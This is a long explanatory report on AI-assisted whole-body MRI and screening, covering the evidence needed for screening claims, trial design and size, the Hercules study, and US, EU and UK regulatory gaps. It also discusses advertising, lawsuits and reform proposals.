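Supporters can reply that the technology behind cheap scans also lets hospitals do more of them. Software that builds a sharp MRI picture from less data allows the NHS to carry out 14% more scans on average, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026). By November 2026 the NHS had installed it in 54% of compatible scanners, and a full rollout could allow up to 162,000 more checks a year. The NHS in England also gained 125 CT and MRI scanners in two years.

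Mass private screening could use up much of that gain. If 1% of England's roughly 46 million adults had a whole-body scan and 30% of those scanned needed follow-up, that would be about 138,000 people. Some would need only an ultrasound or a visit to a doctor, but others would need several scans. Faster scanners also produce more images for radiologists to read, as the Royal College of Radiologists pointed out when politicians promoted the software (AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR critiques U.K. government's MRI exam estimates*).

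AI could also reduce the work of reading scans. In the Swedish MASAI trial, it cut radiologists' readings of mammograms by 44%. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI in some form, but only one in five told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload so far. MASAI's saving came from dropping most second readings, so a hospital where one radiologist already reads each scan would save time only if AI made that reading faster or replaced it.

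Choosing whom to scan could improve cost-effectiveness more than faster machines would. If twice as many people per 1,000 benefited and nothing else changed, including prices, Alexander's estimate would fall from $108,000 to about $47,000 per QALY. Guniganti and Kierans favour selecting people at higher risk, but a company that did so would have to turn away many of the healthy customers who now buy its scans.

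## What evidence an AI screening claim should have to show

Nobody has measured how many people a whole-body scan helps, but whether a seller needs that evidence depends on what it offers. A company that offers to measure muscle and fat can test its scanner in a few weeks, while one that offers to prevent cancer deaths needs a trial lasting years.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Comparison | What to measure | Usual source of error |
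|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures body composition | Repeat scans of varied volunteers | An established method | Size of the error, agreement between repeats | Volunteers unlike the customers |
| Detects lesions | Test on images the software has never seen | Biopsy results and later diagnoses | Sensitivity and specificity | Too many large, obvious lesions |
| Finds cancer in healthy people | Study that follows everyone scanned, including those with clear results | Cancers diagnosed later | Cancers found and missed, false alarms, follow-up tests | Missed cancers that nobody counts |
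| Finds cancer earlier | Randomised trial | People not offered the scan | Advanced cancers per 1,000 people in each group | Harmless early cancers, too short a follow-up |
| Prevents deaths | Large randomised trial with long follow-up | People not offered the scan | Deaths from the cancers sought, and all deaths | Too few people, or scans in the comparison group |

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments, uses a similar scale (UK NSC, 2026). It asks for analytical validity (the test measures what it should under laboratory conditions), clinical validity (it identifies people with the disease in the group that would be screened) and clinical utility (its effect on everything from invitation to treatment, including harms and costs). A claim to measure body composition needs only analytical validity, while a claim to prevent deaths needs all three.

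Midjourney plans to start with body composition. Even that requires care, because customers will compare one month's scan with the next. Suppose repeat measurements of one person's muscle vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilograms. Two readings of someone who has not changed will then differ by up to

1.96 × √2 × 0.5 = 1.4 kilograms

in 95% of cases, so a customer who seems to have lost a kilogram may have lost nothing.

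*Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), which the committee has since withdrawn and replaced, set detailed rules for software that detects lesions. Researchers had to finalise the software before testing it on British mammograms that had not been used to train it, without adding extra cancers to the sample. The guidance also required the lower end of the confidence interval to be good enough for use. If software finds 18 of 20 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 70%. If it finds 180 of 200, the lower limit is 85%. If one person in 100 has cancer, a study would need to scan about 20,000 people to include 200 cancers.

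An AI reader in an established screening programme may not need a new trial that measures deaths. The interim guidance accepted evidence of accuracy alone if the software found the same kinds of cancer as radiologists, in roughly the same proportions. If it found a different mix, such as more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, researchers had to count interval cancers or follow patients for longer. A randomised comparison like MASAI is a good way to do this. Evidence of accuracy alone isn't enough for a whole-body scan, because no earlier trial has shown that finding the mix of diseases it detects saves lives.

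### What a national programme has to satisfy

James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote the World Health Organization's 1968 list of ten screening principles. The principles require, among other things, an important disease with a recognisable early stage, an acceptable test, an accepted treatment and agreement on whom to treat, but they do not mention randomised trials. UK NSC's *Criteria for a population screening programme* builds on their work. Its 20 criteria include a requirement for trials showing that a programme reduces deaths or illness. UK NSC (2026) explains that screening needs stronger evidence than many other kinds of care because it involves large numbers of people who feel well, most of whom will never develop the disease.

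Several other criteria would be hard for a whole-body scan to meet. The programme needs an agreed cut-off between normal and abnormal results, an agreed policy for investigating positives, and enough staff to carry it out. For a scan that looks for dozens of diseases, experts would have to agree on a cut-off and a policy for each one. Under the last criterion, planners should expect public pressure for more frequent and more sensitive tests, and should have a scientific justification for what they offer. Prenuvo's yearly memberships have no such justification yet, since nobody knows the best interval between scans.

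*A critical review of the screening criteria ratings and recommendations*, which covered 30 adult conditions, found that the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) can recommend a programme that does not meet all of its criteria. At its March 2026 meeting, UK NSC (2026) backed regular PSA tests for men with a harmful *BRCA2* gene variant and a relevant family history, based on an evidence review, a computer model and consultation. It rejected prostate screening for men in general as likely to do more harm than good. UK NSC's *Evidence review criteria* accepts that trials may be impractical or unethical in some high-risk groups, but expects them wherever they are feasible. That exception does not cover healthy adults, who are not a high-risk group and are numerous enough to recruit for trials.

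The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) has moved from advising against AI towards testing it. *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (UK NSC, 2021) advised against using AI in breast screening because it could make the programme either better or worse, and no study had compared a whole programme with and without it. For diabetic eye screening, UK NSC (2026) reports that some systems are now as good as the first human grader and that the NHS could test them in live services. *UK National Screening Committee position statement on evidence required for multicancer detection*, published in May 2026, includes imaging in its definition of tests for many cancers at once, so it appears to cover whole-body MRI.

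### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on how many people would die without screening and how many of those deaths screening prevents. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual approximation is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who die of cancer without and with screening. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a benefit or harm when there is no effect to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. If 2% of unscreened people die of cancer during the trial, the results are as follows.

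| Fall in cancer deaths | Deaths per 1,000, without and with screening | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 and 16 | 17,000 |
| 10% | 20 and 18 | 73,000 |
| 5% | 20 and 19 | 300,000 |

A trial must be about four times as large to detect an effect half the size. It must also be larger if the participants are younger, because fewer of them would die of cancer. If only 0.5% would, detecting a 20% fall in those deaths takes about 70,000 people per group.

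Refusals reduce the benefit a trial measures, because researchers have to count everyone they assigned to screening, including those who never came. If a scan cuts cancer deaths by 20% among people who have it, but only 60% of those invited accept, deaths in the whole group fall by 12%, and the trial needs about 50,000 people per group to detect that difference. People in the comparison group who buy their own scans also reduce the measured benefit.

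Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that if only about eight people in 1,000 benefit from a whole-body scan, a trial would probably need hundreds of thousands of participants. That seems too pessimistic if the benefit is mostly fewer cancer deaths. If scans prevented four cancer deaths per 1,000 people, half of Alexander's number, a trial of about 35,000 people could detect the fall from 20 deaths per 1,000 to 16. Some people may benefit only after the trial ends, in which case it would need to be larger or longer. But the benefit he estimates is large enough for a fairly ordinary trial to test. A trial of 150,000 people, Brawley's upper figure, could detect a fall of about 10%.

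### Cheaper designs

Most of the expense of a traditional trial comes from recruiting people, examining them and following them for years. Researchers can avoid much of this expense by randomly choosing whom to invite from a population register and then counting cancers and deaths in national records. People in the comparison group continue their usual care and never have to attend a clinic for the trial. Finland chose whom to invite at random when it introduced bowel screening in 2004, as researchers did in the British aneurysm trial. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) lists 362,165 people in the Finnish trial.

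A trial costs even less when it can use an existing screening programme. The British EDITH trial of AI in mammography has a budget of £11 million for nearly 700,000 women, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. That is about £16 per woman, partly because the women are having mammograms anyway. Whole-body MRI has no such programme, so a trial would also need funding for the scans.

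A health service can also introduce a test region by region, in random order, and compare regions that have it with those still waiting. This works well for results that appear quickly, such as call-backs and interval cancers. It is much less useful for measuring deaths, because the comparison ends when the last region starts, and most of the deaths that screening might prevent come years later. Britain's in-service evaluations are a looser version of this design. In March 2026, Scotland began one for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and will screen newborns for an initial two years while it gathers evidence.

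Counting advanced cancers instead of deaths can make a trial smaller and shorter. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated trials of effective screening for several cancers. The trials had a 76% chance on average of detecting a fall in advanced cancers but only a 37% chance of detecting the resulting fall in deaths.

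Rebolj and colleagues used 57 trials to check how closely screening's effect on the number of advanced cancers tracked its effect on deaths from the target cancer. The correlation between the two effects was 0.69 overall, 0.91 for lung cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer. On average, screening reduced deaths from the target cancer by 12% and advanced cancers by 13%. It reduced the share of cancers found at an advanced stage by 21%, but detecting harmless early cancers can inflate that figure. The effect on this share had a correlation of only 0.30 with the effect on deaths, and Rebolj and colleagues advise against using the share as a substitute for deaths at all.

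Sasieni and colleagues, who all worked on that review, now think such correlations are a poor guide. When they simulated screening that reduced advanced cancers without preventing any deaths, the correlation was still 0.41, compared with 0.61 for screening that worked. They also argue that the British ovarian trial doesn't prove a fall in advanced cancer is meaningless, because a trial can be large enough to show fewer advanced cancers but too small to show fewer deaths.

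Sasieni and colleagues would rather test each step of the reasoning directly. Patients with early cancers should survive much better than those with advanced ones, and advanced cancers should account for a large part of all deaths. Liver cancer did not meet the first condition in one Chinese trial, where even patients with the earliest stage did very badly. Researchers should also give the new test to people who have just been diagnosed, then see whether the cancers it can detect are unusually deadly for their stage. Hospitals could do this with whole-body MRI fairly quickly and without screening anyone. If a trial then shows fewer advanced cancers, and the likely costs and harms look acceptable, Sasieni and colleagues would allow a pilot programme to begin before the results on deaths are available. The ovarian trial and NHS-Galleri are good reasons to keep counting deaths during the pilot.

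### What the Hercules study can show

Prenuvo's largest research project is the Hercules study, which began near Boston in 2024. The company planned to scan 100,000 adults and gather data over ten years, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Chodakiewitz, Venstrom and colleagues describe two "arms" in *The Hercules study*, but people in both get the scan. One arm pays full price, and the other gets a 50–100% subsidy. The official record, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Observational Study On The Accuracy Of Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, correctly lists it as a single-arm observational study.

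Hercules could provide good evidence that the scan finds cancer in healthy people. Polaris had 24 cancer cases. If 1.5% of Hercules's 100,000 participants have cancer, the study will include about 1,500, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about two percentage points. The study could also show how well the ONCO-RADS and CSD grades predict disease, and how many tests and biopsies follow each grade.

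Chodakiewitz and colleagues plan to compare the findings with diagnoses after 12 to 18 months. As in Polaris, that may be too short to reveal slow cancers that the scan missed. The ten-year plan could reveal them if participants stay in touch or the researchers can check cancer registries.

The study's main measures also include the stage at detection. Without an unscanned group, it can report only the share of cancers that were early-stage, a kind of figure that Rebolj and colleagues reject. It cannot show whether the number of advanced cancers fell, because nobody will know how many there would have been without scanning.

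The effect on deaths is even harder to measure. Researchers might compare participants with national death rates, but people who buy scans tend to be richer and may smoke less. If that alone made them 20% less likely to die of cancer, the comparison would show a 20% lower cancer death rate even if the scans did nothing. Recruiting more people would make the misleading figure more precise but no more accurate. The same problem affects the study's promised cost-effectiveness results, since they also depend on how long people would have lived without a scan.

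Prenuvo could use its subsidised places to make a randomised comparison. It planned to give them to between 10% and 50% of participants, or up to 50,000 people. If 100,000 people applied for 50,000 free scans, the company could choose by lottery and follow those not chosen through death records. If 2% of that group died of cancer and everyone chosen had their scan, the study could detect a 12% fall in cancer deaths. Prenuvo would pay for no more scans than it already planned to subsidise. It also seems to have plenty of willing customers. Imaging Technology News reported that it had completed more than 200,000 scans by September 2026.

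### Software that changes during a trial

A trial that measures deaths may take ten years, and few developers will leave their software unchanged for that long. Google's mammography reader had already gone from version 1.0 to 1.2 before the NHS study reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. An update can change which cancers the software finds, as the Norwegian comparison of two versions showed.

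Researchers can use one version of the AI software throughout a trial, which gives a clear result, but hospitals may no longer be able to buy that version when the trial ends. Or they can allow updates and test the policy of using up-to-date software. The comparison of deaths is still fair, because both groups are followed over the same years, but the result is an average over several versions. A trial of several products gives a similarly broad result. EDITH will test five AI systems at 30 sites, so its overall result should stay relevant after any one of them is replaced, though one product could perform poorly even if the average is good.

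The interim British guidance sensibly required a new review for significant upgrades but not for routine ones that left performance basically unchanged. For software that learns continuously, it favoured occasional system-wide updates, each evaluated beforehand, because constant small changes could let performance drift. A new version that matched the old one's accuracy on the same women, and found much the same cancers, would not always need its own trial.

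If a trial keeps every scan, researchers can run the new version on all of them and see which decisions change. But if only the new version flags a woman, no doctor will have investigated her at the time, so nobody can be sure whether she had cancer or, if she did, whether it was harmless. Test results also become less reliable when developers use the same images too often. If a developer tests 20 versions on the same 200 cancers, and all have a true sensitivity of 85% and unrelated errors, the highest score will be about 90% by chance. The committee therefore supported a national set of test images in 2021 but warned that each developer could use it only a limited number of times.

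### What a report should contain

Even a well-designed study is hard to judge if its report leaves out the harms. For an AI screening test, readers need at least the following:

- every follow-up test, biopsy, operation and complication, including those at other hospitals, per 1,000 people screened
- the type, grade and stage of the cancers found
- interval cancers, the length of follow-up, and how many people the researchers lost track of
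- results by age and risk
- the software version, the threshold for an alarm, and the date of any change to either
- how radiologists used the software, including how often they overruled it

Two checklists cover much of this. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is for randomised trials of AI and covers the software version, the skills its users needed, the handling of poor-quality images and an analysis of errors. STARD-AI, published in 2025, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy and covers in more detail the data behind the software and whether the software works equally well in different groups. Following either checklist doesn't correct a weak design, since Hercules could meet every item in STARD-AI and still have no comparison group.

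Researchers should also publish their main measure before they see any results. That is how readers could tell that NHS-Galleri had missed its goal.

### Whether the standard is too high

Trials that count deaths usually take one to two decades, and Rebolj and colleagues acknowledge that the technology may be obsolete before the results appear. If a test does save lives, some people who might have lived will die during the wait. A rule that only wealthy companies or governments can afford to satisfy could keep useful tools off the market.

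Most AI tools do not need a long trial to show that they save lives. Software that sharpens images or helps radiologists find the same cancers faster can rely on much quicker studies. Only a company that claims to save lives has to show that it does. But a company can claim only to find lesions and let customers assume that finding them saves lives. Companies that make this smaller claim should tell customers plainly that nobody knows whether the scan will help them live longer.

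Trials can also be faster than they used to be. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* distinguishes early signs that screening works from early signs that it does not. Signs that it does not work could end a trial years early and free the money for a better test. UK NSC's *Multi-cancer tests in screening* (2025) likewise calls for more agile methods but says they should not lead to "a watering down of standards".

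The objection is strongest for a scan with a small benefit. Preventing one cancer death per 1,000 people would be worthwhile if the scan were cheap and the harms were minor, but proving that benefit would take about 600,000 participants. Cheap scans also make trials cheaper, though. At $100 each, scans for the 300,000 people in the screened group would cost $30 million, and with the capacity Midjourney hopes to have by 2031, its machines could do them in 13 minutes. Follow-up would cost more, about $180 million by Alexander's figures, not counting biopsies. Selling the same 300,000 scans without a trial would lead to the same follow-up costs without showing whether the scans had saved anyone.

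## What regulators require and where the gaps are

An American company can sell whole-body scans to healthy people without first running a trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the scanner and state authorities license the doctors, but nobody has to approve the decision to scan people who feel well.

### How scanners reach healthy people in the United States

Most new imaging devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. For CT, the chain of comparisons goes back to scanners sold before Congress gave the agency power over medical devices in 1976.

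In July 2026, NeuroLogica, a Samsung company, received clearance for a CT scanner whose uses include lung cancer screening, without having to study patients. Innolitics (2026) reports that its engineers scanned test objects, measured the noise and sharpness of the images and compared them with those from an earlier scanner. This is reasonable because large trials had already shown that CT screening saves lives among heavy smokers, and the new scanner only has to make similar images.

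Whole-body MRI has had no such trials, and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner doesn't need them. The evidence it must provide depends on the device's intended use, as stated by the manufacturer. Federal rules list an MRI scanner as a "magnetic resonance diagnostic device", so the manufacturer can get clearance for taking diagnostic images without including screening in the intended use.

A doctor may then use the scanner for something else. The U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition ...". This freedom makes sense because the FDA would otherwise have to supervise ordinary medical decisions, and because doctors often find a new use for a device before its manufacturer has studied it. But it also lets a clinic offer a use that the manufacturer could not promote without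 more evidence.

The protection applies only within a "legitimate health care practitioner-patient relationship". *Full-body MRI scans are selling reassurance doctors say they can’t deliver* (Joseph and Neporent, 2026) notes that companies often sell the scans without a referral from the customer's doctor. A doctor who works with the company can order the scan instead, so the relationship requirement probably prevents few sales.

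| Route to the US market | What the maker must show before selling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General wellness policy | Nothing, if the product is low-risk and makes only wellness claims | Sleep tracker |
| Exempt from 510(k) | Nothing, but it must register the device and later report injuries | Midjourney's first scanner |
| 510(k) | Similarity to a device already on sale | MRI and CT scanners |
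| De Novo | Safety and effectiveness of a new kind of low- or medium-risk device | First software of its type |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies | Galleri blood test, under review |

Even premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review route, may not require proof that a screening test saves lives, since the agency is leaving clinical benefit out of its decision on Galleri.

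### AI that reads the scans

Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan usually needs its own 510(k) clearance. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from this requirement. The exemption would have let a manufacturer with clearance for one product sell others of the same kind without a new review, if it monitored them after sale and met conditions on transparency and training.

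The company's case was about access. *Closing the AI innovation gap*, on its website, puts AI's share of American diagnostic radiology tasks at around 1%, far below the share in other regions, and predicts a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The shortage estimate looks much too high. The government projects a 10% shortage in 2038, which would equal 42,000 people only if the country needed 420,000 radiologists, roughly ten times as many as it has.

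RSNA opposed the petition, noting that developers have trained most imaging models on past records and run few prospective trials. It also objected that the exemption would cover new products as well as small changes to old ones.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey describes its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one type of detection software, the agency had at first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applications came from companies that already had a clearance, so experience with one product did not guarantee good evidence for the next.

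The petition also argued that radiologists would notice if the software made mistakes. The FDA replied that a doctor looking at a screening mammogram often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. If the software were reviewed only after sale, some of its mistakes would therefore be found only after patients had unnecessary procedures.

The FDA still lets manufacturers make some software updates without a new application if it has already accepted a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the company will test them. This suits software that improves every few months, and it doesn't seem to have kept devices off the market, since the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. But these reviews mostly check how accurately software performs its task, and they don't establish whether the extra cancers it finds would ever have harmed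 anyone.

### Midjourney and the wellness rules

In the United States, wellness products face the lightest rules. Under *General Wellness* (2026), a policy revised on 6 January, the FDA does not intend to check whether a low-risk wellness product counts as a medical device. To qualify, the product must not pierce the skin, sit inside the body or rely on technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could injure people without special controls.

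The revised policy also covers some non-invasive sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, as long as the maker does not intend them for medical use. These sensors can show trends, compare users with their own baselines and suggest seeing a health professional, but they can't name a disease or describe a result as abnormal. The policy excludes any product intended for screening. Law firm Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) warns that the new wording is ambiguous in places and that companies may find it hard to apply.

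These limits prevent a wellness company from claiming to diagnose cancer, but they could make an alarm more frightening. The company can only tell a user that a reading is outside the usual range and that a doctor might help. It can't reassure the user, as a radiologist could, that a spot is almost certainly a harmless cyst.

Midjourney's first scanner will have slightly more oversight than a wellness product. Midjourney's *On Medical Device Development* explains that the company wrote to the FDA in February 2026 to ask how it would classify the scanner. In June the FDA replied that the scanner was a medium-risk (Class II) device but exempt from 510(k), because it would measure body composition and not diagnose or treat anything. The agency placed it in the same legal category as impedance plethysmographs, which measure the body's electrical resistance, although the scanner uses ultrasound.

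The company must still register the scanner, report injuries and follow labelling rules. It accepts that the reply "isn't a stamp of approval" and that each diagnostic claim will need a stricter review.

Starting with muscle and fat is a sensible way to test a new machine and should be much safer than starting with cancer. But detailed images could show more than muscle and fat. Midjourney promises that customers can get a copy of their scans, and in its announcement it imagines them discussing the data with doctors and "AI friends". A customer could upload the images to a chatbot, which might point out a lump on a kidney. The customer would then face the same decisions as someone who had bought a diagnostic scan, but without a radiologist's report, even though Midjourney had never claimed to detect lumps.

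The company's staff could also face a dilemma if they noticed what looked like a large tumour, because telling the customer would come close to diagnosis but keeping quiet would be hard to defend. Publishing a policy for such cases before the spa opens would at least let customers know what to expect.

Midjourney's promotion also goes well beyond measuring muscle and fat. The company has suggested that enough early imaging could avoid 30% of all deaths, but its regulatory page says the scanner is not intended to prevent any disease. The company reconciles these statements by describing diagnostic abilities as future goals. That distinction is legally important, but people may still have the 30% claim in mind when they book a scan.

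Privacy law leaves another gap. Midjourney expects its first scanner to fall mostly outside HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records held by hospitals and insurers. The company intends to meet that standard anyway and to let customers delete their scans, but for now these protections are mostly promises.

### The CT clinics of the early 2000s

The same arrangement allowed an earlier boom in whole-body CT scans, which American clinics began selling to people without symptoms around 2000. FDA's *Full-Body CT Scans* warned that the agency knew of no scientific evidence that the scans did more good than harm. The agency prohibited manufacturers from promoting CT scanners for this purpose but explained that it did not regulate the practitioners who used them. FDA's *Whole-Body CT Screening* added that no manufacturer had submitted data to support such promotion.

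KevinMD's *Ads for body-imaging health screens may mislead* (2004) describes a study in which a quarter of newspaper ads for body-imaging scans promoted the technology as FDA-approved. The agency had approved the scanners for general imaging, but not for screening. Almost none of the ads and brochures mentioned risks or advised readers to talk to a doctor first.

The scans also exposed healthy people to X-rays. Relias Media's *Ads for elective body scans not full image* reports a 2004 study that found the dose from one scan was only slightly lower than the average dose in some groups of atomic-bomb survivors. Those survivors had received low doses but still had a higher risk of cancer.

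Many of the clinics offering whole-body CT scans had closed by 2005, after demand fell. The federal government never banned the scans, and the boom produced little evidence on whether they helped anyone. *Total-Body CT Screening*, a policy of the large American insurer Aetna, still notes that no randomised trial has shown a benefit in people at average risk. If whole-body MRI follows the same course, millions of people could be scanned without anyone learning whether the scans work.

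### Europe and Britain

European rules require more evidence about the device but leave a similar gap. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, though some older devices can stay on sale under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028. As in the United States, the rules depend on what the manufacturer says the device is for. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients normally needs an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body.

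Manufacturers must show a clinical benefit, which can include a benefit related to diagnosis. A company could therefore comply by showing that its software finds lesions accurately, without showing that patients live longer. The regulation also forbids misleading claims about what a device can do. It largely leaves the decision to scan a particular person to doctors and national law.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. The requirements may make AI readers more reliable, but they don't include proof that screening with AI saves lives.

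Britain divides responsibility for screening between several bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices, and the Care Quality Commission inspects clinics in England. The UK National Screening Committee advises governments only on public programmes and has no power to stop a private company. A company can therefore legally sell a scan that would fail most of the committee's criteria, provided the scanner and the clinic meet the rules that apply to them.

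### Why MRI escapes the rules for X-rays

Several countries restrict the screening itself when it uses radiation. In Germany, doctors may use X-rays or CT to screen people without symptoms only if the federal government has approved that kind of screening. It has approved mammography and, since 2024, low-dose CT for heavy smokers aged 50 to 75. Clinics can't decide on their own to sell whole-body CT screening.

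British law is less strict. Outside an organised programme, a qualified practitioner must justify each X-ray or CT scan of a person without symptoms, taking account of professional and official guidance, and must document the reasons. In the United States, the FDA notes that some states have rules for screening programmes that use radiation, but most of the agency's own controls apply to manufacturers.

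MRI and ultrasound do not use ionising radiation, so radiation-protection laws do not apply to them. But most of the possible harm from whole-body screening comes after the scan, from biopsies, operations and the treatment of harmless cancers. Surgery to remove a small kidney mass, for example, is equally risky whether the mass was found by CT or MRI. In many countries, no other law requires anyone to weigh these later harms when screening people with MRI or ultrasound.

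The Netherlands avoids this gap by requiring a government licence for any population screening for cancer, whatever technology it uses. Its ban on whole-body MRI screening rests on this law. The ban protects people from an unproven scan, although some Dutch customers can cross the border to get one.

### What advertisements leave out

Since regulators rarely judge the service, many customers depend on what the seller tells them. The 11 Australian websites that made 188 statements of benefit and only 14 of harm left out more than the risks. Schwitzer quotes further results from the study, which the *Medical Journal of Australia* published in 2026:

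| What the website left out | Websites, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Any mention of harm | 5 |
| Evidence for its claims | 9 |
| Professional advice against scanning people without symptoms | 10 |
| Any mention of controversy | 10 |

Counting statements is a crude measure of balance, because one clear warning could be more useful than several vague ones. The lack of evidence on the websites is a more serious problem. They instead promised peace of mind, clarity and control over one's health, and appealed to trust in doctors.

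Social media is another source of one-sided information. Nickel, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Promotion of Health Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis or Overuse*, set out to analyse 1,000 popular Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests, including whole-body MRI. Scimex's *Reels and TikToks are likely leading to overuse and overdiagnoses* reports that posts tended to be more balanced if they mentioned evidence or came from doctors or people with no financial interest. Some posts claimed a full-body MRI could test for up to 500 conditions.

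Advertising authorities can act against specific false claims. *Adverts for DIY prostate tests banned over ‘misleading’ cancer diagnosis claims* (Clarke, 2025) reports that Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) banned ads for home prostate tests and supplements in December 2025. The ASA was concerned that the ads could make it harder for people to know when to see a doctor. According to the ASA's *JR Biomedical Ltd*, the material behind one ad for a home PSA test included a charity's risk checker, which explained that an infection or an enlarged prostate can also raise PSA and that a cancer diagnosis needs more tests.

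A promise of "peace of mind" is harder to rule against, because some customers do feel calmer after a scan. Authorities also depend heavily on complaints. The blog post *Phoenix Hospital Group* describes how its author reported a British ad for full-body cancer MRI to the ASA and to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. A company may have replaced an ad by the time an authority rules on it.

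In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against clinics that make health claims without reliable scientific evidence. Australia has a law that seems to fit the problem more closely, because it forbids advertising that encourages people to use regulated health services unnecessarily. The main difficulty there may be enforcement, which is why Moynihan and his co-author want regulators to investigate doctors who take part in misleading promotion.

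### Lawsuits over missed findings

Customers can also sue, and the best-known case concerns an alleged missed finding. Sean Clifford, then 37, paid $2,500 for a whole-body MRI at Prenuvo's New York clinic and had a stroke in March 2024. In *Clifford, Sean et al vs. Weiner M.D., William A. et al* (New York State Supreme Court, 2025), he and his co-plaintiff argue that the radiologist overlooked a narrowed and partly blocked artery in Clifford's brain, and that a correct reading would have prevented the stroke.

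Prenuvo tried and failed to move the case to private arbitration. It then asked the court to apply California law, which limits malpractice damages, but lost that argument too, as Radiology Business' *Whole-body MRI provider Prenuvo loses bid to limit damages* reports. Neither decision settled whether the radiologist made a mistake or whether treatment could have prevented the stroke.

Clifford had signed a consent form warning that no test can detect every disease (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such a warning can be a defence when a scan misses something that MRI shows poorly, but it is a weaker one if the radiologist overlooked a visible problem.

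Lawsuits may make readings more careful, but they could also increase false alarms. A patient with a missed cancer or stroke can point to the image and the injury that followed. Someone who had a biopsy for a harmless lump will find it harder to sue, because the doctor probably followed a guideline. An overdiagnosed patient has almost no chance, since nobody can prove the cancer would have stayed harmless. A company worried about lawsuits is therefore safest reporting almost everything, the opposite of what Alexander and Geiger recommend.

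### Proposals for reform

Moynihan and his co-author suggest banning direct-to-consumer promotion of unproven screening tests. A milder rule would let companies advertise only what they have shown. A clinic could say that its scan finds cancer in one or two people per 100, but would have to add that nobody knows whether finding it helps them live longer. People could still buy the scan, and companies would have a reason to run trials because they could advertise a successful result.

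Opponents can reply that adults can judge advertising for themselves and that restrictions favour companies that are already well known. A complete ban in the United States would also have to comply with the constitutional protection for truthful commercial speech. The milder rule avoids most of these objections, but it would need to cover what an ad implies as well as what it states. Otherwise, companies could replace claims about survival with stories of grateful customers.

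**Outcome registries.** Governments could require every seller of whole-body scans to report its findings, follow-up tests, complications and later cancers to a central registry. Medicare did something similar when it began covering lung screening in 2015, paying only if the clinic sent data to an approved registry. A registry would show which companies sent unusually many people for biopsies, and it would stop companies from publishing only their best results. The cost would fall most heavily on small companies, and customers might object to sharing their records. Like the Hercules study, a registry would have no unscanned group, so it could not show whether the scans save lives.

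Schwitzer reports that the critical JAMA article of May 2026 also promoted a new consent statement for healthy people considering the scan. A good statement would explain that for every 1,000 people scanned, about 300 may hear of something that needs follow-up and about 15 may learn that they have cancer, while the number who will live longer is unknown. Consent rules preserve people's freedom to choose and cost very little, but they can't protect patients who wait longer because of other people's follow-up. The rules would probably work best if they required a conversation like Weill Cornell's before payment and gave people time to change their minds.

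Requiring sellers to pay for follow-up, which Britain's RCGP supports, would protect taxpayers and make the price of a scan better reflect its full cost. On Alexander's figures, follow-up tests and biopsies cost about $700 per person scanned. Including them would raise the price of a $2,000 scan to $2,700 and that of a $100 scan to $800, so the rule would most affect the cheap mass scanning that Midjourney hopes to offer.

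Higher prices would exclude more people, although others had been covering part of the true cost of those people's scans. A bigger concern is that a company that pays for every follow-up test would have a reason to report less. That could reduce needless tests, but it could also lead the company to play down a dangerous finding. Charging each company a fixed fee per scan, based on average follow-up costs, would weaken that incentive because the company would save nothing by hiding an individual result.

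**Coverage only within studies.** Public programmes and insurers could pay for whole-body scans only for people who join a study. This would let poorer people take part and also produce evidence. If the study chose participants by lottery, it could provide the unscanned comparison group that private sales lack. But public money would go to a scan that may not work, perhaps at the expense of proven care. Unless private sales were restricted too, as Moynihan and his co-author propose, people in the comparison group could buy their own scans.

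Supporters of innovation worry that stricter rules would slow useful products, and Harrison.ai has made a version of this complaint about the American market. The concern is strongest when a rule applies to every scanner or AI tool, whatever its maker claims. Rules limited to screening claims would still let hospitals use better scanners for patients with symptoms, and would let Midjourney measure muscle and fat while it gathered evidence for more ambitious claims.
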